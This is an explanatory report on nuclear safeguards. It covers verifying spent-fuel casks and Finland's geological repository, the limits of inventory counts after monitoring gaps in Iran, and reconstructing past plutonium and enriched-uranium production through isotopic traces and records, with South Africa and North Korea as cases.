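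Muons may offer a way round this. Cosmic rays produce these particles in the upper atmosphere. They can pass through metres of steel and concrete, and uranium deflects them more than lighter materials do. Detectors on opposite sides of a cask record each muon's path on the way in and out, and a computer can use many such paths to work out where the heavy material is. Researchers tried this on a cask with 18 assemblies in its 24 slots, and the measurement was sensitive to missing assemblies.

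The method is slow because nobody can increase the natural supply of muons. A detailed image takes a day or longer, according to *Fast verification of spent nuclear fuel dry casks using cosmic ray muons* (2021). The paper uses simulations to explore a quicker test for whether at least one assembly is missing. Muons reveal where heavy metal is but not whether it contains plutonium, so a dummy assembly of natural uranium would look much like a real one. According to *Nu Tools*, muon imaging had not produced an acceptable solution as of 2021. Until one exists, the IAEA has good reason to put two independent devices on a cask.

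### Before the canister goes underground

Finland is about to bury its spent fuel where inspectors cannot reach it. The government licensed a repository in the bedrock at Olkiluoto on 22 October 2026, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The operator, Posiva, may bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The company plans to place at most 60 canisters a year until the 2120s and then fill in the tunnels. Burial cannot begin until the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, completes a final inspection.

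On average, a canister will hold about 2 tonnes of uranium. Plutonium makes up roughly 1 percent of typical spent fuel, so each canister will contain about 20 kg of it, more than two significant quantities. A state would therefore need to divert the contents of only one canister, so D is 1 in the sampling formula. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors would have to check 90 percent of the canisters, so sampling would save little work.

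Finland will measure every spent fuel assembly before disposal. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) describes two instruments that share a rack in the storage pool. In one, gamma detectors circle the assembly and a computer reconstructs a cross-section detailed enough to show a single missing fuel rod.

The other instrument tests for fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. It counts neutrons twice. During the first count, the surrounding water and plastic slow neutrons leaving the assembly and reflect some back into it, where they split more atoms and release more neutrons. During the second, a cadmium shield absorbs most of the slowed neutrons before they can return. The ratio of the two counts shows how strongly the fuel multiplies neutrons. Most of the assemblies measured so far had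 ratios between 1.03 and 1.05, whereas fuel that did not multiply neutrons would in theory have a ratio of 0.97. The Finnish measurement campaigns covered 155 assemblies between 2017 and 2025.

After an assembly's final measurement, inspectors depend on an unbroken record while it travels to the encapsulation plant, goes into a canister and descends to the repository. *Containment and Surveillance as a Primary Approach for Safeguarding Geological Repositories* (Baldwin, Haddal and Finch, 2016) proposes a series of one-way gates for this journey. An assembly that fails the final measurement goes back to storage or waits in a holding area until inspectors have resolved the problem. At the entrance to the repository, inspectors check the identity and integrity of each canister. If the record has broken on the way, the canister stays out until they have re-verified it, or the operator takes it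 back.

The gates are useful because a fault becomes harder to repair at each step. If the record breaks between the pool and the encapsulation plant, inspectors can measure the assembly again at the plant. Rimppi and colleagues report that the gamma instrument also works well in air, but the neutron instrument relies on the surrounding water, so it would have to be replaced or used with a substitute for the water, such as plastic. Once the operator has welded the canister shut, neither instrument can measure the bare assembly. The software that the IAEA is developing for the Finnish plant therefore checks the data before the weld, since a day's delay at that point is far easier to manage than cutting open a canister or digging one up.

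*Verifying Spent Fuel Containers Before Deep Geological Storage with Cosmic Ray Muons* proposes a further check after the canister is welded shut, a muon measurement just before burial, as the last chance to test what the state has declared. Inspectors also have to identify each canister. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues pointed out in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (2018) that engraving a number on the outside could start corrosion. Weight or radiation may not distinguish canisters either, because operators load them to be as similar as possible. The alternatives their paper reviewed included a pattern cut inside the lid, which an ultrasonic scanner could read in about five minutes, and a tungsten plate under the lid with a coded pattern of holes. Both were still laboratory demonstrations at the time. In *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological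 Repositories*, Lam Redondo describes a laser system that records the shape of the weld, which would change if somebody opened and resealed the canister.

If inspectors come to doubt a canister after burial, they can still look for signs that anything has been removed. They can monitor the tunnels and shafts while the repository is open, and later use satellite images and seismic sensors to look for undeclared digging. Baldwin and colleagues argue that this is enough, and that the IAEA could drop a canister's accounting record once the canister has entered the repository. But this monitoring protects only against someone retrieving the fuel, and cannot help if the fuel never went in, for example because an operator swapped it for a dummy before the canister was welded shut.

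Dropping the accounting records therefore looks unwise. If engineers discovered in 2060 that somebody could have opened a certain type of seal without leaving a trace, inspectors would want to know which canisters had relied on that type and what the last measurement of their fuel had shown. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must store the data essential to disposal so that the Finnish state can use them after the repository closes.

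## Why can a later count not show what was made or removed during a gap?

Inspectors who re-verify a store of sealed cylinders know what they should find, because the contents were not supposed to change. A workshop's stock normally changes every week as it makes and ships items, so if nobody was watching, inspectors have only the operator's account of how much it should have changed.

Centrifuge rotors, the tall, thin cylinders that spin inside centrifuges, are a good example of the problem. They contain no uranium, so the IAEA could monitor Iran's rotors only under the JCPOA. A state with a secret stock of rotors could equip an enrichment plant that inspectors do not know about.

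### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose inspectors count 1,000 rotors in a workshop's store and then lose camera coverage for seven months. When they return, the operator declares that the workshop has made 400 rotors and that none have left. The inspectors count 1,400, which matches the declaration.

Rotors obey the same stock equation as uranium, with production as the addition. The inspectors have counted the opening and closing stocks, but they did not see the production or the removals, so they know only that:

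production − removals = 1,400 − 1,000 = 400

The count therefore shows the difference between production and removals, but not the amount of either. Each row of this table fits the count equally well.

| Rotors made | Rotors taken away | Rotors in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 1,400 |
| 500 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 600 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 700 | 300 | 1,400 |

If the workshop made 600 rotors and somebody removed 200 in the fifth month, the inspectors would find the same 1,400 on the shelves. A more careful recount would not reveal the removal, because the count is already correct.

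The count does set a minimum for production, since the workshop must have made at least 400 rotors unless some arrived from elsewhere. But genuine breakage makes removals harder to judge. If the operator declares that 50 rotors broke in testing and the inspectors count 1,350, the records match the count again, yet those 50 could be intact in another building. Inspectors can ask to see the wreckage, so the operator's claim is easier to believe if it has kept the broken rotors.

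In Iran, the IAEA lost sight of both production and removals. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2022) explains that since February 2021 inspectors had been unable to see their cameras' recordings of rotor manufacture, or those that would show Iran taking centrifuges out of storage to replace failed ones. They could still count the machines installed at the declared enrichment plants, but they had no information on the stock of rotors.

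### How large could the hidden stock be?

Inspectors can often work out the most that a workshop could have made. If the workshop in the example can make 100 rotors a month, it could have made 700 in seven months. The operator declared 400, so up to 300 could be undeclared. When the final count matches the declaration, the general rule is:

largest undeclared production = capacity × length of the gap − declared production

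The figure of 300 is an upper bound, not an estimate of what happened. It would be the same for an honest workshop that ran at 57 percent of its capacity.

The bound grows with the length of the gap. If the operator keeps declaring 400 rotors every seven months, the bound rises by about 43 a month and reaches 600 after fourteen months. If the operator says the workshop is idle, the bound rises by the full 100 a month, since any production would be undeclared. Sealing a machine slows this growth by reducing capacity. The IAEA had sealed one Iranian machine that had earlier made centrifuge components, but removed the seals in August 2022 at Iran's request.

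The capacity of Iran's heavy water plant at Khondab limits how much it could have made while its output was unmonitored. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors that run on natural uranium need it. In 2017, Iran told the IAEA that the plant could make at most 20 tons a year. Monitoring of its output lapsed in February 2021, and satellite images indicated that the plant was operating before the strikes of June 2025 but not in the months after them. If Iran's figure is right, the plant could have made at most about 86 tons in the roughly 4.3 years between the lapse and the strikes. An IAEA flow meter kept recording until June 2022. If Iran released that data and it proved sound, only the following three years would need an estimate, with a limit of 60 tons. Satellite images can lower the limit further, as in mid-2022, when they showed that parts of the plant had shut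 for maintenance.

Capacity is harder to judge for a workshop. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimates in *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) that one site could assemble a few hundred to several hundred centrifuges a year, whereas an earlier centre could assemble several thousand. The bound therefore changes about tenfold depending on which site is used. The institute based its estimate partly on how many advanced centrifuges Iran had recently deployed, which is reasonable evidence of output but would miss any machines that Iran had assembled and hidden.

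Inspectors can also calculate an upper limit from raw materials. Many advanced rotors are made of carbon fibre. If the workshop had only enough fibre for 500 rotors, then at most 100 could be undeclared, even though its machines could have made 700. This works only if inspectors have kept track of the fibre. The IAEA could not confirm to what extent Iran was making rotor tubes from fibre that had never been under continuous surveillance.

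All these bounds fail if there is a workshop inspectors don't know about. A second workshop making 50 rotors a month would add 350 to the possible total over seven months. Inspectors may know too little even about a declared site. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

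Without a reliable bound, outside analysts have to make assumptions. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons-related programmes, calculates that Iran would have more than 1,300 unused advanced centrifuges if it had made 10 percent more than it installed between February 2021 and May 2025. Those would nearly fill a secret plant of 1,500 machines, which the site estimates would need about as much floor space as a hockey rink. The calculation shows how much a small discrepancy could matter, but nobody has measured the 10 percent, and assuming 5 percent instead would halve the result.

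### Four kinds of gap

How much inspectors can recover depends on what happened to the record. Iran has provided an example of each kind of gap.

From February 2021 to June 2022, the IAEA's cameras kept running in Iran, and technicians serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in the country under seal. If Iran released them intact, inspectors could see production and removals separately at every place the cameras covered. Until then, the recordings cannot narrow the bound on what was made or removed.

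Footage can be lost after it is recorded. According to Bloomberg (2021), inspectors who examined four cameras at the Karaj centrifuge workshop in September 2021, three months after the attack there, found one destroyed, with its storage medium and recording unit missing, and another badly damaged. Inspectors can still use any recordings that survive. Suppose that in the rotor example they have footage of five of the seven months, and it shows 290 rotors being made and none leaving. The operator must then have made the other 110 of the declared 400 in the two missing months. The workshop could have made 200 in that time, so the bound falls from 300 to 90.

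At Karaj, the gap also extended beyond the period covered by the lost footage. The IAEA installed replacement cameras only in December 2021 and could not rule out production at the workshop before then. In a June 2022 report, the IAEA concluded that it could not restore full continuity of knowledge of rotor production, though inspectors could still check whether Iran's declarations agreed with the surviving data.

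After the IAEA removed its JCPOA equipment in June 2022 at Iran's request, there were no recordings to recover. Inspectors have only the operator's records, bounds on capacity, and any physical traces of past production. In a February 2023 report, the IAEA warned that even a satisfactory account of 2021 and early 2022 would not settle what happened afterwards, and that the uncertainty would grow as long as the situation lasted. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran's production had been "significantly higher" than inspectors had previously observed at the declared locations.

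Since the strikes began on 13 June 2025, inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. A new measurement may repair much of the damage, because the uranium may still exist. The IAEA made this distinction in its September 2025 report, saying that the loss of knowledge about uranium inventories "urgently needs to be addressed" but that it would not be able to restore the record for centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. If inspectors find all the uranium in its original form, they do not need to know where each cylinder was in the meantime. If some is missing, or Iran has enriched it further, they face the same problem of unrecorded flows as with the rotors.

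### Why good monitoring afterwards does not help

Suppose the inspectors install new cameras at the end of the seven months, and the cameras work perfectly for five years. The inspectors know exactly what the workshop made in those five years, but the cameras never record the 200 rotors that left in the fifth month. The total for the whole period is still uncertain by up to 300, as it was when the cameras were installed. The cameras might expose the earlier removal if somebody brought the hidden rotors back, but a state that wanted to keep them secret would have little reason to do so.

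In May 2023, the IAEA installed cameras at workshops in Isfahan for rotors and bellows, the flexible joints between rotor sections, about 11 months after removing the earlier cameras. But it reported later that month that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge and would need a new baseline. Any rotors hidden before the new count would be missing from that baseline. By September, the IAEA (2023) still had no access to the new cameras' recordings, so the months since May had become a gap too.

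### What the operator's own records can prove

The IAEA has said that Iran would have to supply all its related records after a return to the JCPOA, and that inspectors would check them for consistency. In the rotor example, inspectors could compare the production log with carbon fibre deliveries, machine hours, electricity use and scrap. If the log lists 400 rotors but the workshop used enough fibre for 600, the operator has to explain the difference.

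Agreement between the records is weaker evidence, because the same operator wrote them. An operator hiding 200 rotors could also leave the fibre used to make them out of the records. If an honest operator's records would agree 95 percent of the time, allowing for clerical mistakes, and a dishonest operator could make them agree 60 percent of the time, agreement would reduce the odds of concealment by only about a third.

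Records from people the operator does not control, such as a foreign supplier's invoices for the fibre, are more useful. Surviving camera footage also helps, since inspectors can compare it with the log for the same months. But a log that is accurate for those months may not be accurate for the rest, especially if the operator knew when the cameras were off.

After February 2021, the IAEA could still check Iran's figures for enriched uranium against its own measurements. Inspectors could only estimate the amount inside the centrifuges and pipes, but they could measure the product once the operator had withdrawn it. For February to May 2023, Iran estimated that its pilot plant at Natanz had produced 16.6 kg of UF6 enriched to 60 percent, and the IAEA measured 17.8 kg. An error of that size is not suspicious, but inspectors could correct it only because the uranium was there to weigh. They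 cannot check Iran's figures for centrifuge rotors this way once the rotors have left the workshop.

### Does the past matter if everything is accounted for today?

One might object that a rotor made secretly in 2022 is dangerous only if it still exists. If inspectors verify every rotor in the country today, the number the workshop made during the gap seems to matter little.

This is right if inspectors have found all the rotors. But their count would miss the 200 rotors in another building, just as it would miss an unlisted cylinder, and the production record was their main way of knowing whether such rotors existed.

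The objection holds when inspectors know the total independently. If a country cannot make rotors and bought exactly 1,000 from a supplier whose records the inspectors trust, then a later count of 1,000 accounts for all of them, however long the gap was. The objection also holds when nothing could have been produced, for example because all the machines were under intact seals and no other workshop existed. Production is then zero, so the number removed is the only unknown in the equation. If inspectors counted 1,000 rotors before the gap and 950 after it, 50 were removed.

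A gap may also be tolerable if the bound is small compared with what a state would need. In the example, 300 rotors would be enough for only a fifth of the centrifuges in a secret plant of 1,500. But the bounds from separate gaps add up, so after five such gaps, enough rotors for the whole plant could be unaccounted for.

Even a complete count of equipment may not show how much it was used during a gap, because the equipment is still there afterward. If inspectors find all 1,000 of a plant's centrifuges in place after seven months, they can't tell from the count whether the operator left them idle or ran them day and night. To find out how much uranium the centrifuges enriched, inspectors need a record of their operation, or they have to find the uranium.

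## How far have inspectors managed to reconstruct an unmonitored past?

Inspectors without records of a reactor or enrichment plant can sometimes reconstruct part of its history from the physical traces its operation left. Neutrons alter the material around a reactor's fuel, and an enrichment plant leaves waste uranium whose composition depends on what the plant was making. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed using such traces to check how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a state had actually made. People who know a plant well could falsify its records consistently, but faking the isotopes throughout a reactor core would be much harder.

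### Reactor graphite

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reactor designed for this purpose makes about one gram for every megawatt of heat sustained for a day, so at 20 megawatts it would make about 6 kg in 300 days. Some neutrons miss the fuel and strike permanent parts of the core, such as the graphite blocks that slow neutrons down in many older reactors. There they turn a few atoms of the graphite's impurities into other isotopes. Operators replace the fuel but normally leave the graphite in place, so it accumulates these changes for as long as the reactor runs. While the changes are small, a simple relation holds:

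new atoms = original atoms × chance of capture per unit of exposure × total neutron exposure

Inspectors can count the new atoms with a mass spectrometer and calculate the neutron exposure at the point sampled. They can then use a computer model of the core to estimate, from the exposures at many points, how much plutonium the reactor produced.

Carbon-14 in graphite is hard to interpret because it forms from nitrogen as well as carbon, and eight parts of nitrogen per million produce as much of it as the carbon does. The nitrogen content also changes over the reactor's life. Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59, which last for tens of thousands of years and do not come from splitting uranium, so contamination from leaking fuel would not distort the result.

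Fetter expected an overall error of about 10 percent, mostly from the reactor model and the operating data. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States later developed a version that uses ratios of stable isotopes. For example, neutrons use up boron-10 much faster than boron-11, so the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls as exposure rises. Because the method uses a ratio, inspectors don't need to know how much boron the graphite contained at the start. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, report that a trial at a British reactor achieved an accuracy of 1 to 5 percent. Inspectors would have to drill samples from a few hundred places in the core.

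Whether 5 percent is good enough depends on how much plutonium the reactor has made. The errors below are based on a significant quantity of 8 kg.

| Plutonium made over the reactor's life | Error of 1 percent | Error of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 0.4 kg | 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg, about 1 significant quantity | 50 kg, about 6 |
| 10,000 kg | 100 kg, about 12 significant quantities | 500 kg, about 62 |

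The method can therefore show whether a bomb's worth of plutonium was hidden at a small reactor, but not at a large one. It also gives only a lifetime total, without dates. If the operator used spare neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a weapon's yield, the graphite cannot show how many went into tritium and how many into plutonium. An operator can also destroy the evidence by dismantling the core and disposing of the graphite.

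### Waste uranium and its age

Enrichment plants leave large amounts of depleted uranium, known as tails, but inspectors cannot tell from the quantity of tails alone what a plant produced. According to Fetter, 1,000 kg of tails containing 0.2 percent uranium-235 could come from making 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent.

Inspectors can use uranium-234, a rare natural isotope lighter than uranium-235, to distinguish between the production of reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. Making weapons-grade uranium takes more separation stages, and the additional stages draw more uranium-234 out of the tails, the depleted uranium left after enrichment. In Fetter's calculation, tails from making reactor fuel would contain 7.2 parts per million of uranium-234, and tails from making weapons-grade uranium would contain 6.4. A mass spectrometer can easily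 detect this 11 percent difference. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10 percent, so inspectors also need to test the ore or samples of the product. If the plant made both products at once, the uranium-234 content of the tails would fall between the two values and fit several possible histories.

A state can also hide the tails if the diversion is small. Fetter calculated that concealing a tenth of US production of highly enriched uranium would mean hiding 100,000 tons of tails, which is hardly practical. But by Fetter's ratio, making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 5 tonnes, which would fit in one of the large tanks the United States uses to store tails.

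Dating the tails makes selective hiding harder. Uranium-235 decays into protactinium-231, and fresh tails contain practically none. About one in every billion atoms of uranium-235 decays this way each year, so ten atoms of protactinium per billion atoms of uranium-235 suggest an age of ten years. If inspectors can date each container, a state that has falsified its records for 1985 must also remove the tails from that year. Fetter gives no error for these dates. Protactinium left over from before enrichment would make the uranium look older than it is, and purifying the uranium again restarts the clock.

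Inspectors can use a faster decay to tell when plutonium was separated from spent fuel. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 each year, and chemical separation removes the americium already there. The ratio of the two can distinguish batches separated only a year or two apart, again provided that nobody has purified them since.

Researchers are also looking for traces they can use when tails or graphite are unavailable. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) describes a method that uses PTFE (Teflon) from enrichment equipment. Alpha particles, mostly from uranium-234, damage the plastic and change how much heat it releases when it recrystallises. In laboratory tests, the change was large enough to detect the dose expected from making material for one weapon, and to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade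 production. Replacing the plastic parts would remove this trace. The paper cites an uncertainty in past enriched uranium production worldwide of plus or minus 120 tonnes, enough for about 5,000 weapons.

Liquid waste from reprocessing may help inspectors reconstruct past plutonium production. Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, use isotope ratios in a waste sample to infer which of three types of reactor the fuel came from. The same calculation estimates how much energy the reactor extracted from the fuel, how long ago it did so, the fuel's original enrichment and the reactor's average power. This work is so far computational, and in practice the method would miss waste in any tank that inspectors were not shown.

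### Particles on surfaces

Swipe samples need much less material. Inspectors wipe a cloth over a surface near the equipment, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles it picks up. The method is good at exposing activity that a state has denied, but poor at measuring how much took place.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, according to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994). The IAEA then sampled the reprocessing plant's waste and the surfaces around its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Albright describes repeated inconsistencies in the results, including plutonium in one waste tank that did not match the plutonium in another. North Korea had declared one reprocessing campaign, in 1990, but the samples indicated at least three, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, according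 to Christensen and colleagues. Inspectors could not establish from the samples whether North Korea had separated 100 grams or many kilograms, and outside estimates went as high as 14 kg. The IAEA also could not tell which of two reactors the additional plutonium had come from.

Staff can scrub or repaint surfaces, or demolish the building, though they may miss particles in corners and ducts. Some preparations for a weapon leave no particles to find. In 1992, inspectors took environmental samples at an air force range in the Kalahari desert and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Six months later, South Africa announced that it had once built nuclear weapons. It had dug two test shafts at the range in the 1970s and then abandoned them. The inspectors' finding was correct, since nobody had tested a device there, but they could not have learned from the samples that a test had been planned.

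### South Africa after 1991

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and the uranium core of a seventh, then dismantled them. It returned the last of their uranium to the civilian stock ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991. The IAEA had to establish whether the country had declared all the highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant that had operated for about 15 years without inspection. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) puts the stock at that time at more than 800 kg, with almost 170 kg more already blended into fuel for power reactors. Inspectors could measure the stock, and the opening balance was zero because the plant had been new, but they had no independent figure for production.

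South Africa first offered the pilot plant's operating records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the investigating team thought this insufficient and obtained much more, including the accounts of both enrichment plants, past flows of material and electricity consumption from 1980 onwards. The team also visited every location it asked to see. It was lucky that many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, since safeguards agreements require states to keep them for only five years.

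The team compared the uranium-235 that had entered the pilot plant with the amount in its products and tails, and the figures did not match. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three officials from the IAEA's safeguards department, write in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* (1995) that the difference could be read as missing uranium-235. But the plant's managers had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully and had never measured the nearly worthless tails with much precision, which provided an innocent explanation.

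The IAEA did not publish the size of the discrepancy. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, inferred it from figures that South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation had made public in July 1993, together with an estimate of the tails from other sources. The plant had left about 370,600 kg of tails. On average they contained 0.456 percent uranium-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. That gives:

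370,600 kg × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg of uranium-235

Two standard deviations are 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities. The corporation stated that this was over five times the actual discrepancy, which puts the discrepancy below about 105 kg. Cochran guessed that it was also above 88 kg, because otherwise the corporation would have said "over six times". On these figures, the discrepancy was around four significant quantities.

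A discrepancy of 105 kg is well within one standard deviation, but a much larger loss could have gone undetected in the same balance. Cochran urged the IAEA or the United States to measure the tails better, and pointed out that doing so might increase the discrepancy as easily as reduce it. Even if they had cut the uncertainty in the average enrichment to 0.01 percentage points, two standard deviations would still have been about 74 kg, or three significant quantities.

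So the IAEA needed evidence that did not depend on the tails. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes two further checks. In one, the team re-examined records from particular periods of operation and shutdown, which substantially reduced the discrepancy. Von Baeckmann and colleagues single out the records of highly enriched uranium that staff had recovered after the plant closed. The IAEA gave no figure for the remaining discrepancy.

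The other check was a more exact version of a capacity bound. Cochran, working from outside, estimated that the plant could have made about 950 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent if it had made nothing else after starting up. That estimate depends on guesses about how long the plant took to reach full operation. The IAEA team had thousands of operating records showing which separation units were working each day, how much uranium went in, and what came out. It used these records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the process, to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount was consistent with the declaration.

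A second, larger plant, which made low enriched uranium, also had a discrepancy. The team found that, for one period, the operating records showed far more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounts did. The accountants had entered nominal values, while the operators had recorded figures closer to the real transfers. Inspectors analysed samples from the stored tails, and the results supported the operators' figures. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy.

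This episode also makes the records more believable. They all came from the operator, but engineers and accountants had kept separate books for their own purposes, mostly years before the government decided to admit inspectors. A forger would have had little reason to make the two sets disagree and leave tails in the store that proved one of them wrong.

South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers, and by March 1993 it had destroyed most of the weapons programme's classified papers. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium sent to that programme, but the records of highly enriched uranium survived and indicated that all the material supplied for weapons had been returned. Von Baeckmann and colleagues still acknowledge some uncertainty, as there always is when a large nuclear programme first comes under safeguards.

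### North Korea's fuel rods in 1994

North Korea's plutonium came mainly from a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986 and held about 8,000 fuel rods. North Korea shut the reactor down for 70 days in 1989 and said that it had replaced only a few hundred damaged rods. Christensen and colleagues calculate that if it had replaced the whole core, the removed fuel would have contained 8.8 kg of plutonium, slightly more than one significant quantity.

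The rods still in the reactor could have shown whether North Korea had replaced only a few hundred rods, as it claimed, or the whole core. Fuel accumulates caesium-137 in proportion to the energy it has produced, and inspectors can measure the caesium's gamma rays from outside the rod. They planned to measure about 300 rods. If North Korea's account was true, the replacement rods would contain noticeably less caesium than their neighbours. If the operators had replaced everything, caesium levels would vary smoothly from rod to rod. Christensen and colleagues very roughly estimate the method's accuracy at 1 to 5 percent, although none of the experts they interviewed would say how precisely it could have determined the amount of missing plutonium.

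The measurement depended on knowing where each rod had been in the core. Fission is faster at the centre than at the edge, so a rod with little caesium might be a replacement from the centre or an original from the edge. Inspectors who know the positions can tell these apart by comparing each rod with those that surrounded it. Otherwise, they can see only that the amount of caesium varies between rods, which it would whether or not any had been replaced.

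According to the United Nations, the IAEA had proposed a way of unloading the fuel that would preserve this information, but North Korea began unloading without it. In late May 1994, with almost half the fuel already out, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, warned that the chance to select and secure rods for later measurement would be "lost within days" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). By 22 June, a British minister had told Parliament that North Korea had removed all the rods without letting the IAEA verify where they had been (Hansard, 1994). The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records the Board's finding that North Korea had prevented the agency "from verifying the history of the reactor core".

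The rods went into storage under IAEA surveillance, where they stayed until 2003. Inspectors could account for the fuel, but counting and sealing the rods could not restore the arrangement that had given them value as evidence.

Christensen and colleagues argued in 2013 that the reactor's graphite still held another record. Their figures suggest that it would have been precise enough to show whether North Korea had removed a full core in 1989. The fuel unloaded in 1994 contained about 28 kg of plutonium. With a full core removed in 1989 as well, the reactor would have made about 37 kg in total, and a 5 percent error on that is less than 2 kg, far smaller than the 9 kg in question. Later operation makes the problem harder. The paper lists two more fuel loads containing about 27 kg of plutonium between them, so the possible totals rise to roughly 55 and 63 kg, and the 5 percent error to about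 3 kg. Inspectors would now have to subtract everything the reactor has made since 1994, and any error in that figure would carry over into their answer about 1989. They would also need North Korea's permission to drill into the core.

The same paper makes a bolder claim for antineutrinos, particles that reactors and their fresh waste emit and that no practical shield can stop. It calculates that detectors outside the buildings could have exposed the 1989 unloading by the end of 1993, either by monitoring the reactor from a neighbouring site at the time or by detecting the reprocessing waste later. But these calculations leave out background noise, which the paper estimates at hundreds to thousands of times the signal for both measurements. Neither would have worked above ground with the detectors available in 2013.

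### Why the two cases came out differently

North Korea had physical evidence at least as good as South Africa's. Inspectors could have used its rods and graphite to estimate past production to within a few kilograms, while South Africa's tails left hundreds of kilograms uncertain. But North Korea controlled the reactor and was unwilling to let inspectors use the evidence. Nickel-59 will remain in the graphite for many thousands of years, but it is of little use to inspectors unless they are allowed to take a sample.

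South Africa's cooperation would not have been enough, however, if the old records had been gone. If the operators had kept only the required five years of records, those records would have started in September 1986, leaving undocumented more than eight of the nearly twelve years in which the plant made highly enriched uranium. Inspectors would then have had little beyond interviews and a material balance with an uncertainty of 21 significant quantities.

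Inspectors also had very different amounts of time. In South Africa they could return for two years, compare records and ask for more, because neither the records nor the tails were changing. At Yongbyon the decisive evidence lasted a few weeks, and they could not recover it through later negotiations. If the IAEA knows which evidence is about to disappear, it makes sense to secure that first, even before deciding how to analyse it.

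All these methods depend on nuclear reactions, radioactive decay or enrichment having changed the composition of material that still exists. Making centrifuge rotors involves none of these processes, so it leaves no cumulative record in a workshop like the one that running a reactor leaves in its graphite.

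## What did the IAEA lose in Iran between 2021 and the strikes of June 2025?

From 2021 onwards, IAEA inspectors lost the record of Iran's centrifuges, including the rotors and bellows that go into them. They also lost the record of its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills extract from mined ore and that plants later convert into UF6. Inspectors went on verifying Iran's declared enriched uranium until the strikes. They were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, two days before the first attack.

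Iran kept letting inspectors verify its enriched uranium, which its safeguards agreement covers. The other monitoring came from the JCPOA, and Iran ended it in stages.

| | Before 23 February 2021 | February 2021 to June 2022 | June 2022 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared enriched uranium | Verified | Product verified, gas still in the plants estimated | The same |
| Centrifuges installed at declared plants | Counted | Counted | Counted |
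| Centrifuges in storage | Monitored | Recordings sealed in Iran | No record |
| Rotors and bellows | Declared and verified | Recordings sealed in Iran, some missing | No record, then new cameras whose recordings the IAEA could not see |
| Heavy water | Verified | Readings sealed in Iran | Satellite images of the plant |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Verified | Recordings sealed in Iran | No record |

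The uranium record also became less exact. Inspectors could no longer visit the enrichment plants on any day they chose, and the IAEA could only estimate the total stock. Its estimate for the most sensitive material, uranium enriched to 60 percent, was still close to what inspectors had measured. In August 2022, the IAEA estimated that stock at the equivalent of about 85 kg of UF6, and inspectors had by then verified the production of 86.8 kg. They could also still take a full physical inventory at each declared plant once a year.

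### The last complete record

The IAEA's report of 23 February 2021 gives an idea of how exact the lost record had been. Since the previous quarterly report, Iran had produced 7.0 metric tons of heavy water and recovered another 4.0 tons by purifying contaminated stock. It had shipped 5.4 tons abroad and used 2.2 tons in research on compounds for medical use. The earlier stock was 128.0 tons, so the books balanced:

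128.0 + 7.0 + 4.0 − 5.4 − 2.2 = 131.4 tons

Inspectors had monitored all of these activities continuously and verified the stock of 131.4 tons on 15 February, but they could not draw up such a balance again.

The figures also cast some doubt on Iran's declared capacity of 20 tons a year for the plant, which works out to about 5 tons a quarter, not 7. The plant may run faster in some months and stop for maintenance in others. But if it could keep up the faster pace all year, the upper bound of about 86 tons on its unmonitored production before the strikes is too low.

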